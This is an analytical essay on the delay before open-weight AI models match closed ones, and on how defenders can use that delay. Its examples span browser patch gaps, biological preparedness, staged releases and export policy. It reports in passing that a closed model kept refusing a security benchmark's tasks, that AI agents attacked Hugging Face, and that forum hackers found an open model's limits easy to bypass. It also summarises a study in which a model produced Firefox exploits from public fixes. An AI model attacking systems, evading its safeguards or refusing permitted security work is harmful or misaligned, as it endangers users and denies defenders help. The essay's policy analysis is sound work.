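Getting fixes to users has become harder, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before the update containing it reaches users. Security engineers call this interval the patch gap. It used to matter less because few attackers had the skill to turn a fix into an attack in time.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to produce a working attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

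The whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment, so the first attacker would pay much more than $1,000. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open models. They also make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

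Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If fixes appear in the public code evenly through the week and each ships in the next update, a fix waits three and a half days on average. An attacker who needs two days would be ready before the update for five out of seven fixes, and one who needs 12 hours would be ready for 13 out of 14. These estimates leave out the time users take to install the update, and some fixes probably wait longer than a week.

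The lag for this kind of attack had already ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and had urged defenders to install fixes faster.

A software maker can shorten the patch gap without any change in AI policy. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. According to Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Mozilla fixed a previously unknown flaw that their attacks had relied on, and announced on 29 October that it would schedule some repairs so that fewer are visible but not yet installed at the same time. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, also considers deploying repairs the hard part, now that AI can find flaws faster than people can.

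### Defences that take years

Some defences take far longer to put in place than a software update. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests preparing for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She presents these as a sketch and gives no timetable.

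The Covid-19 vaccines show how fast one of these defences can be developed. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine in December, about 11 months later. That was exceptionally quick and built on years of earlier research. With a lag of seven months, a vaccine developed that quickly would still come four months too late, not counting the time needed to make enough doses. A programme that took three years would come 29 months too late.

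Nothing suggests that the lag in biology is long enough to avoid this. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well as hacking ones. (These tasks don't directly measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.)

Defenders who can't finish within the lag have to start before the first closed model has the ability. Forecasts and deliberate delays both add time:

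time to spare = warning + lag + added delay − time needed

The three-year programme would need at least 29 months of warning and added delay combined. It is hard to imagine every developer withholding a model that long. Toner therefore wants AI companies to keep testing how much their models help people make biological weapons, so that governments have warning before models gain an ability. She thinks the evidence about models helping novices make known pathogens was already clear enough to begin work, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

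Preparing early because of a forecast can waste money if the forecast is wrong. For biology, the waste may be small, since protective equipment and disease monitoring also help against natural epidemics.

### The case for buying time

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. She thinks a policy of permanently preventing dangerous abilities from spreading would fail, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

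She does support limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, but warns that it may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for adapting in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that limiting the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses.

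Different ways of delaying release affect different people. Withholding weights delays everyone who would have used that model but couldn't have built one. Withholding a paper mostly delays other developers, by about six months in Cottier's guess for GPT-3. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to selected defenders first, then opens a paid service, and publishes the weights last or not at all. This can eliminate the selected defenders' wait for access.

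Delay is useful only if defenders use the time. If a hospital starts its repairs only when an attack makes the news, a three-month delay just postpones the attack and leaves the hospital equally exposed.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a careful developer can't delay attackers much if its rivals publish anyway, because attackers can use the first adequate model to appear, whoever made it. Suppose three developers would publish comparable weights five, six and eight months after the closed model. If the first waited three more months, attackers would still have a model after six months, so the wait would delay them by only one month. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes some American companies slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones press ahead.

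However, very few developers publish models near the frontier, so an agreement would need only a handful of them. The two leading Chinese developers have already shown some restraint without a formal agreement. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in late October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November.

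These delays were short. Two weeks is about long enough for a browser update but makes almost no difference to a hospital. Moonshot also weakened the model by removing hacking-related material from its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores, and the weakened model still did better than its predecessor. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability, which leaves it free to match what closed models can already do.

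Delay also hurts defenders, who lose tools when developers hold back open models. Even a one-month delay would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Withholding open weights wouldn't have prevented that attack, because the attackers were a closed developer's own agents.

Open models appeal to defenders partly because they rarely refuse requests, and investigating an attack can look much like planning one. SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work. But hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past the same model's limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking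 threat* (2026).

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can. The Hugging Face case supports Delangue for organisations whose skilled security staff can start using a new model immediately. It is weaker evidence for hospitals, which are slow to adopt any tool. Developers could answer part of Papadatos's objection by giving many more defenders access to closed models that don't refuse security work.

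Selective early access raises a worry about power. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, and planned to extend it to everyone in its Daybreak Red security programme. Small software projects outside such a programme have flaws too, but they have to wait for access while attackers look for other ways to find those flaws. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A delay with an end date concentrates power only for a few months. But if the same privileged group gets every new model first, it is permanently ahead, and the private companies that choose its members have their own commercial interests.

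Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation can gain only a few months. They are right about the length, but whether a few months are worth having depends on the defender, as the sum shows. The browser makers can do a lot with that time.

It is also unclear whether early release would have done much harm. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He expected release to accelerate existing trouble, not to cause a sudden disaster. A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed soon afterwards. Lambert says he is nervous about his view but largely stands by it, pointing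 out that an attacker who has an exploit still needs several more steps to do harm.

The wave is ambiguous evidence, because reports of flaws also increase when defenders search harder. A bigger weakness in Lambert's comparison is that defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 came out, and Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws with it. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release may therefore be partly due to the delay, and they are weak evidence of what a release in April would have done.

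### Policy on open weights in late 2026

The US government tests closed and open models at different times. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks covers certain closed frontier models and reportedly leaves out open ones. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 only after its weights were public. In Britain, AISI likewise planned to test Kimi K3 after Moonshot had published it. Defenders can learn from such tests how much time they have left, but the results come too late to affect the release. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", although he suggested testing all powerful models.

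Other American measures concern who uses Chinese models and who gets chips. *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, and that on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American computing through data centres in third countries. The administration was also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, adds that officials had stopped short of punishing the Chinese developers. The Treasury Secretary had said in July that the government could sanction those guilty of stealing intellectual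 property through distillation.

A disclosure rule might embarrass a company such as Airbnb into changing suppliers, but criminals won't file disclosures. Restrictions on computing and distillation could delay the next open model by making it harder to build. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

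China, whose companies make the leading open models, went further in a draft rule. On 16 October its ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 items that would need a licence. Exporters had to start registering at once, while the government was still collecting comments on the draft. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws.

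It would also cover the weights and source code of some general models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes two tests. One covers models that have at least 2 trillion weights and were trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public order. The other covers models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Running a covered model abroad would count as exporting it.

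The effect of China's draft export controls on open releases is uncertain. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry as saying that technology already public is exempt and that open-source development will get automatic licences. But a new model's weights aren't public until the developer releases them, so the effect depends largely on whether officials treat that first release as an export and how automatic the licence is. Moonshot published the roughly 3 trillion weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the draft had not stopped even very large releases by then.

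The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless a model passes the Act's threshold for "systemic risk". Developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act neither requires a waiting period between a closed model first showing a dangerous ability and the release of an open model that has it, nor gives defenders early access to the closed model.
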